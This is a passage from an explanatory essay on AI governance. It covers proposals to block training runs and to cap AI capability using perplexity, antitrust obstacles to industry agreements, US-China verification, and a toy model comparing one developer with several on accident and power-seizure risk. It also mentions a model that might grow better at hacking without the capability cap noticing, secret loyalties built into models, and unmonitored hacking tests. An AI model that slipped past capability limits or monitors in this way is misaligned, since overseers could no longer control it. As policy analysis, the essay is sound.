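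The power to block training may matter more than any fine. A company that expects superintelligence to make it the richest in history could treat a fine as a business expense, but it could not pay to avoid a ban. Officials could abuse the same power to help a favoured company or punish a critic, so Amodei would make them follow a well-defined administrative process. He also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states may exceed, which would keep a state from using looser rules to attract companies, as Arizona could with self-driving cars.

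The law may not pass soon. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

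#### A shared limit on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose limiting AI's capabilities relative to people's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold.

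An enforced limit would reduce the payoff for going fast alone, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. If the limit kept a developer from using most of its lead, so that it got only 2, the game would become a stag hunt. But Altman and Brockman did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until somebody settles those points, a developer that goes fast alone still gets 4.

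They suggest measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. The measure is convenient because developers can calculate it with little computation and compare models on the same text. But it may miss some dangers, because further training could make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

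#### Why companies can't simply agree

Competition law is one obstacle to a private agreement, because it generally forbids rivals to agree on prices or on how much they will sell. If the five coach managers met in a hotel and agreed to check brakes weekly and raise fares by a fifth, a prosecutor might suspect a cartel using safety as an excuse, and in some trades she would be right. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A law avoids this problem because companies can obey it without making an agreement with one another. A regulator could also publicly approve particular agreements after checking that they did not fix prices.

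### Agreements between states

No court can reliably fine the United States or China for breaking an agreement on AI. The main penalty is that the other side stops complying too, so the value of cheating depends largely on how long it stays hidden. A secret training run that inspectors discover within two months gives the cheater a lead of about two months before its rival responds, while one that stays hidden for two years might give it a decisive lead. Verification between states therefore has to be fast as well as accurate.

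The talks so far have not reached that stage. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not restrict either side's AI. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

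Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation while keeping its lead. He would block exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese developers from using data centres remotely, and crack down on *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. A larger lead would leave more room for precautions, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But China may see the controls as hostile, and hostility makes a race more dangerous. China would also have less reason to sign an agreement that made its disadvantage permanent.

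### One developer or many?

The surest way to end the race between frontier AI companies is to leave only one developer, which governments could do by merging the companies into one project or licensing only one of them. But if that developer's leaders used its AI to seize power, nobody else would have AI strong enough to stop them.

Suppose five racing developers together have a 25% chance of causing an accidental disaster, a single developer has a 5% chance, and each leader has some chance of being someone who would try to seize power. An attempt succeeds 80% of the time without rivals and 5% of the time against four rivals with comparable AI. A third arrangement keeps all five developers but enforces a limit on them, which cuts the chance of an accident to 10%. The table gives the overall chance of an accident or a successful seizure of power.

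| Chance that a leader would try to seize power | One developer | Five, racing | Five, under a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 27% | 12% |
| 30% | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 43% | 34% | 21% |

All the inputs are invented, but the pattern would hold for many other inputs. The overall risk more than triples between the top and bottom rows with a single developer, but rises by only about a quarter with five in a race. Concentrating control makes the outcome depend much more on the character of whoever is in charge. In this example, one developer is safer than a race as long as a leader has less than about a 35% chance of being a would-be dictator.

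Supporters of a single developer can add that inspectors would have only one company to watch, and that there would be less danger of one of several careful developers misjudging a model and releasing it. Opponents can answer that running the only developer would be the most powerful job in the world and would attract people who want power, so a bad leader might be more likely with one developer than with five. A lone developer would also have no competitor to notice its mistakes. Altman and Brockman favor keeping several companies because competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They run one of those companies, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A single American developer would also still be racing China.

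The third arrangement looks best in the table partly because the calculation leaves out the regulator. Whoever enforces the limit can decide which company may train its next model, and a corrupt government could use that power to favor one company. The danger is smaller if several bodies share the power and courts can review what they do. But those checks slow decisions, which could matter if a dangerous model were already running.

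### When the diagnosis is wrong

People who mistake a structural failure for an individual one tend to look for better people. They may replace a chief executive, but the successor faces the same rivals. They may found a more careful company, but that adds a competitor to the race. Or they may give one trusted group control over everyone else, which is the hardest mistake to undo because a group with that much power can refuse to give it back.

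The opposite mistake, blaming structure for a failure that individuals could prevent, wastes time. OpenAI could have monitored its hacking tests in July 2026 without a treaty or a new law, but a manager who believed that only global coordination could make AI safe would have had an excuse to leave the monitor off. Governments can also overreact to a race that is weaker than they think. If they create an agency with sole control over advanced AI when better inspections would have been enough, they gain little safety and add the danger of a seizure of power.

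Real cases usually mix individual and structural failure, so it makes sense to begin with measures that help with either and are easy to reverse. Embedded evaluators are a good candidate. At OpenAI, they might have noticed that nobody was monitoring the tests. They would make it riskier for an executive to order a secret loyalty built into a model, and they could tell a company's rivals whether it was keeping to a shared limit. For any of this to work, someone other than the company has to choose and pay the evaluators, and the company must not be able to dismiss them for what they report.
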